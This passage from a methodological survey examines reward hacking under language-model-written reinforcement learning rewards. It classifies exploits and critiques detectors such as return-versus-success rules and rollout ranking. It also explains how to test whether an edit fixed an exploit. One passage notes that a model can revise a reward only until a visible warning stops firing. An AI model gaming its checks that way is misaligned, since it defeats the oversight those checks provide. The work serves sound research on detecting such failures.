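The policy may have lingered with the key anyway, because it found the bonus before it found the goal. Or it may have needed more training, since the probe run lasted only 500 episodes. Recordings of a few failed episodes would help distinguish these explanations. If the agent usually had the key and lingered with it, the bonus is a likely cause. If it usually failed to pick up the key, the bonus is very unlikely to be the cause, because an agent without the key never receives it.

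### Results that look like exploits

People sometimes call it "reward hacking" whenever a generated reward leads to bad behaviour. At least four other problems can be mislabelled this way, and each needs a different response.

A coding bug is a fault in a program, while an exploit is something a policy does, and the two can occur together or separately. In the empty-gripper example, measuring the wrong height was the bug and raising the empty gripper was the exploit. DeepSeek's function with the undefined `np` had a bug but never trained a policy, so no policy exploited it. The circling agent exploited code that had no obvious bug, since the program was written to reward forward steps and did so.

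A policy can also fail to learn. Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write rewards for a simulated robot hand opening a drawer. When GPT-4 did not first describe the motion in words, it often rewarded an open drawer but omitted a reward for approaching the handle. A hand that never gets near the handle does badly at both the task and the generated reward, so the obvious repair is to add the missing step rather than close a loophole.

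*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) includes a case that is harder to classify, where the task was to stack one cube on another. Policies trained on the first generated rewards didn't solve it reliably. In one set of runs, where the prompt included an example reward from another task, human comments on the videos helped to raise the success rate from zero to one. The improvement was smaller when the first reward was poor. As with the robot arm that scored zero, readers need the generated return to tell whether the early policies were exploiting their reward or had learned nothing.

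A reward can score every successful rollout above every failed one and still train a poor policy, because the agent may almost never succeed and so have little to learn from. Poor performance under a well-aligned reward like this is a learning problem.

A policy can complete its task and still behave unsafely. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) extended Eureka to policies that train in simulation and then run on real robots. They note that a simulated robot can often get a higher task score by overworking its motors or moving unnaturally. Eureka selects rewards by task score, so a reward that penalises motor torque may lose to one that doesn't. The generated reward and the task score are both high in this case, and the robot does what the score measures, but neither accounts for the strain on the motors. Ma, Liang and colleagues use this point to argue for putting safety instructions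 in the prompt. They don't describe a particular reward, so the example has no return or success rate to record.

A safety term can create an exploit. Ma and colleagues warn that if someone adds such a term afterwards and it dominates the rest of the reward, the robot may become far too cautious. Suppose that a walking robot gains 1 point per step for speed and loses 3 for torque. A robot that stands still gets 0, which beats the −2 per step it would get for walking. Standing still is then an exploit, even though a return of zero doesn't look suspicious.

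The last of the four is an unwanted style of movement. Xie and colleagues had a model write a reward for making a simulated four-legged robot lie down. The instruction didn't specify an orientation, and after the robot lay down, the user replied that its torso "should be top down, not bottom up". In a separate test of the same task, the researchers watched 100 rollouts and judged 98 successful. A policy that follows an ambiguous instruction in an unexpected way hasn't necessarily exploited the reward, and here the user clarified the instruction and got a policy that satisfied it.

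Style and safety problems can be hard to separate, and the distinction may depend on where the policy will run. Yu and colleagues found that their planner produced fast, dexterous movements that worked in simulation, where they might only have looked odd, but that real hardware could not perform. They added a reward term for steady movement before using a real arm.

### The fields of an exploit entry

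These cases suggest what someone should write down when they find an exploit. For the circling agent, the paper by Wang and colleagues supplies the following:

```
responsible term:      +0.02 for each forward step
observed behaviour:    walks in circles
generated return:      described as high, no figure
fitness score:         about 5% success
candidates and seeds:  one reward function, number of seeds not given
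found by:              the researchers, in a review of generated rewards
rollout evidence:      none in the paper
```

This description links a specific term to a specific behaviour, which is more than readers usually learn about a discarded reward. It omits the step limit and the size of the circles, so estimating how much reward the agent got from circling required assumptions about both.

*Responsible term.* The best evidence is a rollout with the value of each reward component at each step. For the empty gripper, it would show the lift and hold terms giving reward while the cube stays on the table. If several terms give reward at once, the rollout shows where the reward came from but not which term the policy learned to pursue. Retraining without one of them would be a better test. The cause can also be a missing term, such as a penalty for pushing through an obstacle, so the field should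 allow for that.

A description of an exploit should include what a viewer would see the agent do. For example, another person can check "alternates between stepping forward and turning, and never picks up the key" against a recording. "Hacks the reward" is a conclusion that could apply to any of the cases above.

An entry should compare the generated return with the return from doing the task properly under the same reward code. The circling agent earns more than five times as much as an agent that does the task properly when rewards are simply summed, but about the same when they are discounted. An entry should therefore give both the summed and discounted returns, along with the discount and the step limit. In a grid world, it is easy to write out a successful sequence of actions and add up its rewards. For a robot hand, it may be necessary to take a successful policy trained on a different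 reward and score its rollouts with the generated one.

The fitness score entry should say what counts as success and how many episodes the figure covers. Some tasks have no yes-or-no definition of success. Wang and colleagues also trained simulated robots on two such tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and their software recorded every episode as a failure. It then issued reward-hacking warnings for policies with high returns. A fitness score of "not defined" would have been more accurate than zero.

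If the same reward leads to circling in nine of ten training seeds, the reward is probably at fault, but if it happens in only one, that run may have been unlucky. Counts of affected seeds and candidates both need a total, including how many candidates someone examined, since an exploit in two of 16 candidates means less if nobody looked at the other 14. Noting which candidates share a parent also helps, because five rewards that inherited the same forward bonus are better evidence that the bonus is harmful than that the model often invents it.

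*Who or what found it.* Naming the observer helps readers distinguish which of the other fields rest on direct evidence and which are guesses. Xie and colleagues' users saw videos and learning curves but no code, so they could describe a behaviour but only guess which term had caused it. Someone who reads only the code can spot a bonus for holding the key but can't tell whether a policy exploited it. An automatic rule that compares return with success may find a mismatch without identifying either the term or the behaviour.

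*Rollout evidence.* A video is useful, but a saved sequence of states, actions and reward components is easier to check and often much smaller. For the circling agent, a 640-line text file would be enough. The record should also include the checkpoint, the seed and how the episode was chosen. A clip of one circling episode doesn't show how the agent behaved in the others. At 5% success, the agent failed in about 95 of every 100 episodes, and in some of them it may have been stuck in a corner or wandering with the key.

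## How exploits are detected, and how detectors go wrong

A list of exploits contains only those that a person or program looked for and found. If a paper reports none among 80 candidates, the researchers may have studied recordings from all 80 or only checked the winner's score. Readers therefore learn little from an empty list unless they know the detection method, and every method in use misses some kinds of exploit.

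### Comparing return with success

The cheapest method uses two numbers that most loops already have. After each probe run, Wang and colleagues take the mean generated return per episode, $m$, and the success rate, $s$, and apply three rules:

- *possible reward hacking* if $m > 0.5$ and $s < 0.2$;
- *shaping may be too weak* if $m < 0.1$ and $s < 0.1$;
- *learning plateau* if $s$ is between 0.1 and 0.7 and has risen by less than 0.05, in a probe run of more than 1,000 episodes.

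The first rule fits the circling agent, which has a 5% success rate and an estimated return of 6.4 for the tightest circle. But the cutoff of 0.5 depends on the scale of the reward. Dividing every term by 20 would lower that return to 0.32, and none of the three warnings would appear.

The rule also misses any reward flooding in the seed 42 run, where the first reward function rewarded the agent for holding the key. The policy's 29% success rate was above the 20% bound, so no return, however high, could have triggered the reward-hacking warning.

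An exploit with a low return can trigger the wrong warning. A robot that stands still to avoid a torque penalty has a return and a success rate of zero, which matches the rule for detecting weak shaping.

False alarms are just as easy to construct. A later reward in the seed 42 run gave one-time bonuses of 0.5 for milestones such as picking up the key. An agent that picked up the key in every episode and opened the door in a few would pass the return cutoff before ever reaching the goal. The rule would flag it even though it was making ordinary progress. A cutoff set relative to a successful agent's return would not depend on the scale of the reward, but someone would still have to decide how low a success rate is suspicious.

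### A success flag that was always false

The rule failed completely on HalfCheetah and Hopper, the running and hopping tasks where the software counted every episode as a failure. Because $s$ was always 0 while $m$ was around 2,000, the reward-hacking warning fired in every iteration. The language model responded by removing useful reward terms.

Wang and colleagues then turned off the success-based rules for these tasks and compared the mean return in the two halves of the probe run. The new software warns that the return is declining if the second half's mean is below 90% of the first's, and that it has stagnated if the two differ by less than 5%. They also wrote a new prompt for these tasks that leaves out the success rate. The false warnings disappeared, but the scores hardly changed. The table gives mean returns and standard deviations, from six seeds in the last column and ten in the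 others.

| Task | Environment's own reward | One generated reward | Loop with false warnings | Loop with return trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,864 ± 749 | 2,190 ± 405 | 2,040 ± 685 | 2,215 ± 485 |
| Hopper | 453 ± 104 | 485 ± 101 | 525 ± 161 | 472 ± 112 |

On HalfCheetah, the loop with false warnings did a little worse than a single generated reward, as expected if the warnings did harm, but on Hopper it had the highest mean of the four. These differences are small compared with the spread between seeds, so the deleted reward terms are better evidence of harm than the scores. Training length mattered far more on Hopper. The environment's own reward reached 882 when training ran for 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000.

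The return trend also can't serve as a test for exploits, because a policy that has found one will often earn a steadily rising return, which triggers neither warning. With the old rule turned off, the software doesn't check HalfCheetah runs for reward hacking, so the absence of reward-hacking warnings in a log is not evidence that the policy has no exploit.

As printed, the new rule has its own fault when returns are negative. If the mean return improves from −100 to −95, the software would report a decline, because −95 is below 90% of −100, which is −90. This could happen with any generated reward that consists mostly of penalties.

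### Inspecting reward components

A total return doesn't show which term the agent is collecting. Sun and colleagues print a log from CARD for a task in which a robot arm must lift a cube by 0.2 metres. The first generated reward paid 0.5 for every step in which the arm grasped the cube and 1 for having it at the target height, with small penalties for distance and large movements. At one evaluation during training, success was 0% and the averages per 200-step episode were:

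```
grasp reward:       77.25
lifting reward:      0.00
distance penalty:   -3.06
action penalty:     -9.85
```

The grasp reward was 77 at 0.5 per step, so the arm held the cube for about 154 of the 200 steps. The language model read these figures and suggested that the agent might prefer grasping without lifting.

Some arithmetic, which isn't in the paper, supports this reading. Training used a discount of 0.85, and the episode seems to end on success, since a successful rollout in the log lasted 104 steps and a failed one 200. Ignoring the small penalties, an arm that keeps holding the cube earns

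$$\frac{0.5}{1 - 0.85} \approx 3.3,$$

while an arm that completes the lift on its next step earns $0.5 + 1 = 1.5$ and nothing afterwards. Even an arm one step away from success would do better by waiting, which makes this a case of reward flooding.

The component values in a log should also add up to the total. Here they add up to 64.3, but the logged average return is 48.5. The code sums the four terms, so either a figure is wrong or the averages cover different episodes. Software can check this at every evaluation.

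Component values are less useful when the code measures the wrong thing. For the arm that raises its empty gripper, the lifting term increases just as it would if the arm were lifting the cube. Someone has to compare the term with the success rate or a recording to notice the problem. A missing term, such as a penalty for pressing too hard, doesn't appear in the figures.

### Watching rollouts

A person who watches a recording can notice behaviour that no one thought to measure. How well this works depends on the task. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of its authors rated how fully the policies in a sample of recordings had completed their tasks. The correlation between their ratings and the benchmark scores was:

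- 0.78 on Meta-World, where a robot arm does things like pressing buttons;
- 0.57 on MuJoCo locomotion tasks;
- 0.36 on Assistax, where robots assist patients;
- 0.26 on HumanoidBench, where humanoid robots walk, crawl and handle objects.

The study suggests that success on the last two depends on quantities that are hard to judge by eye, such as the force on a patient's arm or the forward speed of a robot with a poor gait. A robot that scratches an itch gently may look much the same on video as one that presses hard enough to cause pain.

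The low correlations don't prove that the raters were wrong, because policies can also exploit benchmark scores. The two raters' completion ratings correlated at 0.83 with each other, which could mean that they judged correctly or that the same camera view misled both. Recording speeds and forces alongside the video would help distinguish these explanations.

### Having a language model read trajectories

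Replacing the human viewer with a model makes it practical to examine every candidate. Lee and colleagues' reward design agent gives a vision-language model evenly spaced frames from a rollout. If a robot drops a cube and picks it up again between two frames, the frames don't show the drop. A model may also score a rollout when the images don't show the outcome, as happened with the badly placed cameras in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. That study recommends giving these models the quantities that the task depends on, such as velocity when the task is about speed.

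CARD uses text instead of images. After training, it selects the rollouts with the highest and lowest returns under the generated reward and samples the state and reward values at ten points in each. Including the high-return rollout makes sense because an exploit should appear there. In the cube log, however, the two returns were 95.4 and 84.7, and the success rate was 0%. Both rollouts were therefore probably failures, leaving the model no successful rollout to compare them with.

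The model can also misread such data. In a later round, it wrote that the grasp reward outweighed the penalties in a failed rollout, but the total return was −15.4, so the penalties must have been larger. Its broader point, that the grasp reward was too large compared with the reward for lifting, could still be right. Sun and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may make fewer errors like this, but the log should include the data alongside the model's explanation so that someone can check it.

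### Ranking successful and failed rollouts

CARD's check before training recalculates the rewards for stored rollouts using the new code. In the strict version of the test, every success must beat every failure:

$$\min_{i \in \text{successes}} \frac{G_i}{T_i} \; > \; \max_{j \in \text{failures}} \frac{G_j}{T_j},$$

where $G$ is a rollout's discounted return and $T$ is its length. Sun and colleagues divide by length because a failed rollout usually lasts longer and would otherwise collect more reward just by continuing. In practice, they calculate how often successes score higher than failures and pass the reward if this share is above 0.8.

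The test rejected two revisions of the cube reward, both of which scored a successful rollout lower than a failed one. Under the first revision, the average reward per step was −1.64 for the successful rollout and −0.17 for the failed one. Under the second, it was −0.82 and −0.08.

The first round has no check because no rollouts exist yet. In later rounds, the check needs at least one successful rollout. The cube log includes one, but its source is unclear because the evaluation printed in the log had 0% success. A record of the check should list the policy that produced each stored rollout.

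Dividing total reward by episode length can also hide reward flooding, because it removes the advantage of a long episode. Under the forward bonus, the tight circle averages 0.01 per step and the 18-step solution about 0.064, so this reward would pass CARD's test even though circling earns far more in total.

A reward can also pass the 0.8 threshold while scoring some exploits above every success. Suppose one in ten stored failures is such an exploit and the reward ranks all the other failures correctly. If each comparison counts equally, the score is 0.9 and the reward passes. The check also can't test for an exploit that no earlier policy discovered, because the stored rollouts won't include it.

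*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced a graded measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, that compares a reward's ranking of rollouts with a person's. For a set of rollout pairs, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives it as

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that tie only for the person. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. With no ties, eight agreements and two disagreements give 0.6.

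This coefficient uses the return under a stated discount and doesn't divide by length. With a discount of 0.99, the tight circle earns slightly more than the 18-step solution, so this pair would count as a disagreement. A person can also rank two successful rollouts, for example when one is rougher than the other. But someone has to supply the rankings, and the coefficient can't reveal an exploit that doesn't appear in any of the rollouts.

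### Testing whether the detector helps

Wang and colleagues tested their three rules by removing one at a time and rerunning the loop with three seeds per task. The table gives mean success rates.

| Task | All rules | No hacking rule | No weak-shaping rule | No plateau rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 93% | 95% | 64% | 97% |
| KeyCorridor | 71% | 100% | 100% | 18% |
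| UnlockPickup | 21% | 25% | 23% | 23% |

The largest change is on KeyCorridor, where success fell from 71% to 18% without the plateau rule. The rule did not cause this drop, although it looks essential from the table alone. It requires more than 1,000 probe episodes, and the default probe run lasts 500. Wang and colleagues confirmed from their logs that it never fired in these runs. The method was effectively the same with and without the rule, and the 53-point difference came from generating and training everything again.

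That makes the other KeyCorridor results hard to interpret. Success rose from 71% with the reward-hacking rule to 100% without it, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that false alarms were causing harmful revisions. This is plausible, but the gain is smaller than the difference between two runs of the same method. They keep the rule partly because they see it as a modest safeguard on UnlockPickup, although success there was slightly lower with it (21%) than without it (25%).

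They also changed the thresholds, using up to five seeds per setting. A lower return cutoff or a higher success bound makes the reward-hacking rule fire more easily. On KeyCorridor, the two changes had opposite effects on mean success:

| Threshold | Fires less easily | Default | Fires more easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return cutoff (1.0, 0.5, 0.3) | 48.2% ± 47.5 | 53.2% ± 44.8 | 74.0% ± 39.7 |
| Success bound (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) | 47.0% ± 48.5 | 35.4% ± 36.5 | 32.2% ± 38.7 |

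If false alarms were the main problem, success should fall from left to right in both rows. It rises in the first row, and the standard deviations are so large that chance could explain either trend. On DoorKey-8×8, the lowest return cutoff gave 80.0% ± 44.7, which is what four runs at 100% and one at 0% would produce.

The sweep also included the plateau threshold, which still couldn't have any effect. Success on KeyCorridor was 100%, 53.2% and 68.8% at the threshold's three settings, so the differences are another measure of how much success varies between reruns.

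Probe length may matter more, because a short run gives a noisy estimate of success. With three seeds each, probe runs of 300, 500 and 800 episodes gave final success rates of 49%, 40% and 100% on KeyCorridor, and 67%, 100% and 98% on DoorKey-8×8. One of the three DoorKey seeds failed completely at 300 episodes. Wang and colleagues suggest longer probe runs for hard tasks. This seems reasonable, but the plateau sweep also produced a 100% result without any real change. Even 800 episodes would have been too few to trigger the plateau rule.

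All these experiments measure how well the final policy performs, which depends on both the warning and how the language model responds to it. They don't measure how often the warnings were correct. To measure that, someone has to examine individual candidates and decide which ones led to exploits.

### What to publish about a detector

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) reports detector error rates, which other papers could also do. Across 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments, its detectors had a precision of 78.4%, meaning that about 22 of every 100 flags were false alarms. Their recall was 81.7%, meaning that they missed about 18 of every 100 real cases.

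These rates may not carry over to another project, so the detector needs to be checked separately for each search. Suppose 20% of the cases in a test set are exploits. A detector with Shihab's precision and recall would then wrongly flag about 5.6% of the harmless cases. If only 2% of the cases in a new project are exploits and the detector has the same error rates, only 23% of the cases it flags will be real exploits.

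For the MiniGrid rule, a useful entry would include the following:

```
rule:              mean return above 0.5 and success below 0.2
measured over:     which episodes of the probe run
able to fire:      MiniGrid and reaching tasks; off for locomotion
firings:           each candidate, with its return and success rate
visible to model:  yes, as a warning in the next prompt
hand check:        which candidates, how chosen, who checked them
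error rates:       false alarms and missed exploits, with counts
```

The field for when the rule could fire would have exposed both the inactive plateau rule and the missing success signal in locomotion. Whether the language model received the warning also matters. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of programs that language models write for robots, records whether the model can see or query whatever judges its work, because a score achieved with that feedback means something different. In a reward-design loop, the model may revise a reward until the warning stops, either by fixing the exploit or only by shrinking the bonuses enough to bring the return below 0.5.

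The hand check should include candidates that the detector didn't flag, since nobody can estimate missed exploits from the flagged ones alone. Suppose a search trains policies on 400 candidates and the detector flags 40. A reviewer watches rollouts from 20 randomly chosen flagged candidates and finds 15 exploits, so the estimated precision is 75%, or about 30 real exploits among the 40. The reviewer also examines 40 of the 360 unflagged candidates and finds two exploits. At that rate, the detector would have missed about 18 exploits among the 360, for an estimated recall of $30/48$, or about 63%.

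The last estimate is rough. Two exploits in a sample of 40 are consistent with anywhere from about 2 to 60 among the 360 unflagged candidates. Even if the reviewer had found none in the sample, the detector could still have missed more than 20 in the rest. The paper should therefore report the counts as well as the percentages. The reviewer should also not know which candidates the detector flagged, because a warning can influence how they interpret an ambiguous rollout.

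## Which revision fixed the exploit

Saying that the model removed the exploit is a causal claim. It means that the policy stopped exploiting the reward because of a particular edit and would have continued without it. A single comparison before and after a rewrite rarely shows this, even if the score improves, because several things usually change at once.

Revisions typically change several things at once, as in the two robot-hand rewards printed by Ma and colleagues. The later version sharpens the rotation term, reverses the distance term, adds a speed penalty, and multiplies the three terms by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, whereas the original just added its two terms. These edits accumulated during the search, so they may come from several rounds. If the hand rotates objects better under the later version, any of these edits could be the reason, and so could luck, since each candidate got only one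 training run. In other systems, training with the revised reward also runs longer or starts from a partly trained policy.

### The revisions in the seed 42 run

Wang and colleagues report the history of one DoorKey-8×8 run (seed 42). Its first reward function gave the agent 0.01 per step for holding the key.

| Reward | Training episodes | Success | Changes from the previous reward |
|---|---|---|---|
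| 0 | 500 | 29% | none (first draft) |
| 1 | 500 | 67% | removes the bonus for holding the key; adds a bonus for getting further right than before |
| 2 | 500 | 78% | raises the door bonus from 0.25 to 0.3; tracks progress separately in each room; adds a penalty for staying on one square for more than 60 steps |
| 3 | 3,000 | 99% | not described |

The first revision removed the holding bonus and added a bonus for moving right, and success rose from 29% to 67%. That gain can't be attributed to removing the holding bonus alone, because the new bonus could have helped even an agent that had never lingered with the key. The next revision made three changes, and success rose another 11 points. Some of that gain could also be chance, since there was only one training run per reward.

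The last row is the hardest to interpret because both the reward and the length of training change. The loop trains rewards 0, 1 and 2 only in probe runs of 500 episodes each. The model writes reward 3 after the last probe, and the loop trains it only in the full run of 3,000 episodes. The results therefore don't show how much of the rise from 78% to 99% comes from the new reward and how much from the longer training. Reward 3 could even be slightly worse than reward 2.

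Wang and colleagues tested the effect of training length over a different range. They trained first drafts for 4,500 episodes, the total in a full run of the loop, instead of 3,000. Average success on DoorKey-8×8 hardly changed, from 58.3% to 57.9%, but on KeyCorridor it rose from 31.2% to 54.8%. So longer training doesn't make up for bad first drafts on DoorKey-8×8. But this particular draft may have been good enough, and 500 episodes may have been too few to show it.

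Another of their experiments may show which revision fixed the exploit. The reward whose success varied by only 0.3 points across ten training seeds also came from seed 42. It was almost certainly a first draft, because the experiment's ten rewards varied by 47.5 points, about as much as first drafts in the main results (47.3) and far more than revised rewards (3.0). If success was counted over the last 100 episodes, as in the main results, a spread of 0.3 points is possible only when nearly all the runs are close to 0% or close to 100%, because at 50% chance alone would produce a spread of about 5 points.

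If this draft is reward 0 in the table, its average over those ten runs would show whether it needed fixing, but the paper reports only the spread. An average near 100% would mean that the first draft solved the task given enough training, even with the holding bonus. An average near 0% would make the bonus a much more likely cause of failure. This draft could also be a different one from reward 0, generated under the same seed number.

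### What the final code rewards

The printed code for reward 3 complicates the history further. It keeps separate records of how far right the agent has got in the room before the door and in the room after it. A comment above these lines describes them as progress "(no continuous reward)", and as printed, the code adds no reward of any kind when the records change.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless list this tracking among the key improvements and say it guides exploration. It can't guide exploration in reward 3, because the agent receives the same reward whether or not it makes progress. Reward 1's bonus for moving right must have disappeared later, but the table doesn't mention this.

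Without the inactive lines, rewards 0 and 3 differ in four ways:

- the bonus of 0.01 per step for holding the key is gone;
- a penalty of 0.02 per step late in the episode is gone;
- opening the door earns 0.3 instead of 0.25;
- staying on one square for more than 60 steps costs 0.05 per step.

Comparing the two programs line by line, and checking whether each difference can change the number the function returns, is a more useful way to start looking for the cause than reading the table of revisions.

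None of the three automatic warnings could have fired in this run if they used the success rates in the table. Those rates were too high to trigger two of the rules, and the probes were too short to trigger the plateau rule. The model therefore revised the code without a diagnosis of this run. It had the old code, the success rate, the mean reward and the fixed list of common failures that comes with every revision request. The list warns against per-step bonuses and suggests "position-based progress tracking", and the first revision followed both pieces of advice.

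The first prompt already included an instruction to use only bonuses that the agent can collect once, but the model added the holding bonus anyway. Repeating the instruction next to the code that violated it may have led to the fix, or the 29% success rate may have. Comparing these explanations requires running the loop with different kinds of feedback.

### Comparing kinds of feedback

Wang and colleagues ran three versions of the loop, with ten seeds each. The full version gives the model the numbers, the fixed list and any warnings that fire. The second leaves out the warnings. The third also leaves out the list, so the model gets only its code, the numbers and a request to write something better. The table shows mean success and standard deviations.

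| Task | Numbers, list and warnings | Numbers and list | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 97.6% ± 3.0 | 87.6% ± 30.6 | 68.6% ± 38.9 |
| KeyCorridor | 86.7% ± 28.5 | 70.7% ± 42.9 | 11.5% ± 10.1 |

The differences, with 95% intervals, show how much of this is clear of chance.

| Difference in percentage points | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Adding list and warnings to the numbers | 29.0 (7.9 to 53.5) | 75.2 (56.0 to 90.7) |
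| Adding the list to the numbers | 19.0 (−10.6 to 47.9) | 59.2 (32.1 to 83.5) |
| Adding warnings to numbers and list | 10.0 (−1.8 to 30.3) | 16.0 (−13.6 to 46.7) |

The list and the warnings together clearly help on both tasks, and the list alone helps on KeyCorridor. When the model was given only numbers, three revisions on KeyCorridor ended at 11.5%, about the same as training on the environment's own reward (11.7%). The average first draft scored 31.2%, so a model told only that its reward did badly may well make it worse.

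The evidence for the warnings is much weaker, since both intervals in the last row include zero. On DoorKey-8×8, almost all of the 10-point gap comes from seed 789, where the loop without warnings reached 1% and the full loop reached 100%. Averaged over ten seeds, that 99-point difference accounts for 9.9 of the 10.0 points. Wang and colleagues treat this seed as a sign, though not proof, that warnings can rescue a hard case. The logs should show whether any warning fired in the full run of seed 789. A warning there would strengthen that reading, but if none fired, the model had essentially the same information in both runs and the 99 points came from chance.

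The KeyCorridor figure of 86.7% also needs care because it comes from the main experiment, not from a new run alongside the other two versions. Reruns of the full method for other tests, with three to five seeds each, had averages including 40%, 53.2%, 55.2% and 71%. The version without warnings scored 70.7%, close to the highest of these, so the warnings may add nothing on this task.

### Different prompts for drafts and revisions

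The paper mainly compares first-draft rewards with revised ones. Revision gained 39.3 points on DoorKey-8×8 and 55.5 on KeyCorridor, and both gains stayed statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The numbers-only control suggested that feedback about types of failure produced the gains, and that simply trying again was not enough. Reviewers then asked for the version with the list and no warnings, and Wang and colleagues narrowed their explanation, writing that "the taxonomy prompt itself is a major mechanism".

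This left a problem with the central comparison, because the first drafts came from the short prompt, while the revisions came from prompts that also contained the list of failures. A revised reward could be better because the model had seen the results of training, or just because it had seen the list. If the list was responsible, putting it in the first prompt would produce the same improvement without any probe runs.

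The numbers-only loop provides the closest to a fair comparison between first drafts and revisions, because neither had the list. On DoorKey-8×8, revisions reached 68.6% and first drafts 58.3%, a gap well within the spread between seeds. On KeyCorridor, revisions did worse than first drafts. Giving the model the success rate and mean reward therefore did not produce a clear gain. A full test would also put the list in the first prompt and compare those drafts with revised rewards.

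In the seed 42 run, the model may have repaired its draft because a prompt listed the fault. The controls make this at least as plausible as the explanation one would draw from that run alone, that the model found the fault from training results.

An older result from *Eureka* supports a broader version of the same idea. The 28.6% drop that Ma and colleagues saw when they removed the component values from the feedback was an average, and the losses were larger on tasks where the robot has many joints to control. They had argued that a task score doesn't show why a reward works, and that the component values show which terms the learning algorithm is increasing. The experiment used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and measured whole searches. It is evidence that detailed feedback made those searches more successful on average, but it provides little evidence about whether any particular edit had its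 intended effect.

### How to test a claimed fix

A direct test changes only the suspected term. For the seed 42 run, it needs four reward functions:

```
A: reward 0 as printed
B: reward 0 without the 0.01 per step for holding the key
C: reward 3 as printed
D: reward 3 with the 0.01 per step put back
```

Someone would then train a fresh policy on each version, using the same learning algorithm, number of episodes and seeds. If agents trained on A linger with the key and agents trained on B finish the task, removing the bonus is enough to fix the first draft. If agents trained on D start lingering again, the bonus is still harmful in the final reward despite the other edits.

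The two comparisons can also disagree. Suppose B is much better than A, and D does as well as C. Removing the bonus would then be one way to fix the first draft, but something else in reward 3, perhaps the higher door bonus, would be enough without that removal. If A and B both fail, either the bonus was harmless or the draft had another fault. Testing every combination of the four differences would take 16 reward functions, which is practical in a grid world but rarely in a detailed robot simulation.

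*Number of seeds.* Suppose the old reward fails in every run and the new one succeeds in every run. With three seeds each, an exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.10, because randomly splitting three failures and three successes into two groups of three would separate them completely one time in ten. With four seeds each, the p-value drops to 0.03. Results are seldom this clean. If the old reward fails in five of ten runs and the new one in none, the p-value is also about 0.03, so ten seeds each is sensible when the budget allows it.

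Running ten seeds for A and B at the full training length would take 60,000 episodes. The main DoorKey-8×8 result took up to 45,000, including probe runs. Testing every revision this way in a search of 400 candidates would therefore take too much compute, but testing the one or two fixes described in a paper's text is feasible.

If both rewards are run with the same seeds, the runs start from the same policies and, if the software is set up for it, use the same sequence of grids. The runs diverge as soon as the rewards lead to different updates, so matching seeds removes only part of the noise.

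A test of whether the exploit has gone should measure the behaviour itself, for instance the number of steps between picking up the key and opening the door. Success rates alone aren't enough. The new code's reward components no longer include the suspected term, but it is easy to run the old term over the new policy's rollouts and see how much reward it would have given.

A drop to zero can also be misleading, because an agent that never picks up the key can't linger with it. The exploit counts as fixed only if the agent still reaches the point where it used to go wrong and then carries on with the task.

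Every edit can create a new loophole or change how a failure looks. The penalty in reward 3 applies when the agent's position stays the same for more than 60 steps, so an agent that shuffles between two squares avoids it. Shuffling earns no reward, so it isn't strictly an exploit, but a count of agents standing still would fall to zero while just as many failed the task. The agent that walked in circles in the earlier DoorKey example would also have avoided this penalty. Someone therefore has to watch new rollouts, including some from runs with good scores, without deciding in advance what to look for.

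### The model's explanation of its edit

Language models usually explain their revisions, and the explanations tend to be plausible, but they are most useful as hypotheses about which term to test first. In the seed 42 run, the model had no recordings or component values, so it had no evidence of whether the agent had lingered with the key. Anything it wrote about the agent's behaviour was a guess based on the code and two numbers.

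People's explanations need the same checking. Wang and colleagues write that the second revision responded to an agent that "plateaus at 67%". But the 67% came from a single 500-episode probe, which is too short for their own plateau rule to apply, and the 78% under the next reward came from a new policy. Nothing published about the run shows that the first policy had stopped improving.

Agreement between a person and a model doesn't establish the cause either. In a separate check, Wang and colleagues labelled the main fault in 49 generated rewards and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label them independently. When the model labelled the fault as flooding or a misunderstanding of the environment, its label matched theirs in 32 of 34 cases. It identified all 17 misunderstandings but only 15 of the 23 cases of flooding. Across all categories, the labels agreed for 35 of the 49 rewards. This is decent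 evidence that two readers can recognise the same faults in code, but both could be wrong in the same way about whether a fault caused the bad result.

An explanation is testable if it implies a prediction. For example, the explanation "I removed the holding bonus because the agent was collecting it instead of opening the door" implies that policies trained on the old reward hold the key for long stretches in failed episodes. Someone can check this against a saved rollout in minutes, before retraining.

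### Policies carried over between rewards

All of this assumes that each reward trains a fresh policy, as in Wang and colleagues' loop. They mention that continuing from the probe policy would save computation. But it would also make the cause of any improvement harder to find, because a policy can keep behaviour it learned from terms no longer in the code.

*Eureka*'s best-known demonstration shows how much the starting policy can matter. To make a simulated hand spin a pen, Ma and colleagues first used Eureka to find a reward for turning the pen to random orientations and trained a policy on it. They then kept the same reward code and continued training that policy on a sequence of target orientations that makes up a spin. After this extra training, the policy spun the pen for many cycles in a row. Before it, the policy couldn't complete a single cycle, and neither could a policy trained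 from scratch on the spinning targets.

The successful and unsuccessful attempts used the same reward code. Someone who copied that code and trained a new policy on pen spinning would most likely fail, and might conclude that the published reward doesn't work. Ma and colleagues describe both stages and present the comparison as evidence for training in stages, so their readers can avoid this mistake.

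Other systems carry policies over in every round. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, argue that a single reward shouldn't have to guide a policy all the way from random movement to mastery. Their system, ROSKA, revises the reward and the policy together. For each new reward, it mixes the parameters of the best earlier policy, $\theta_{\text{best}}$, with random ones, $\theta_0$:

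$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{best}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0.$$

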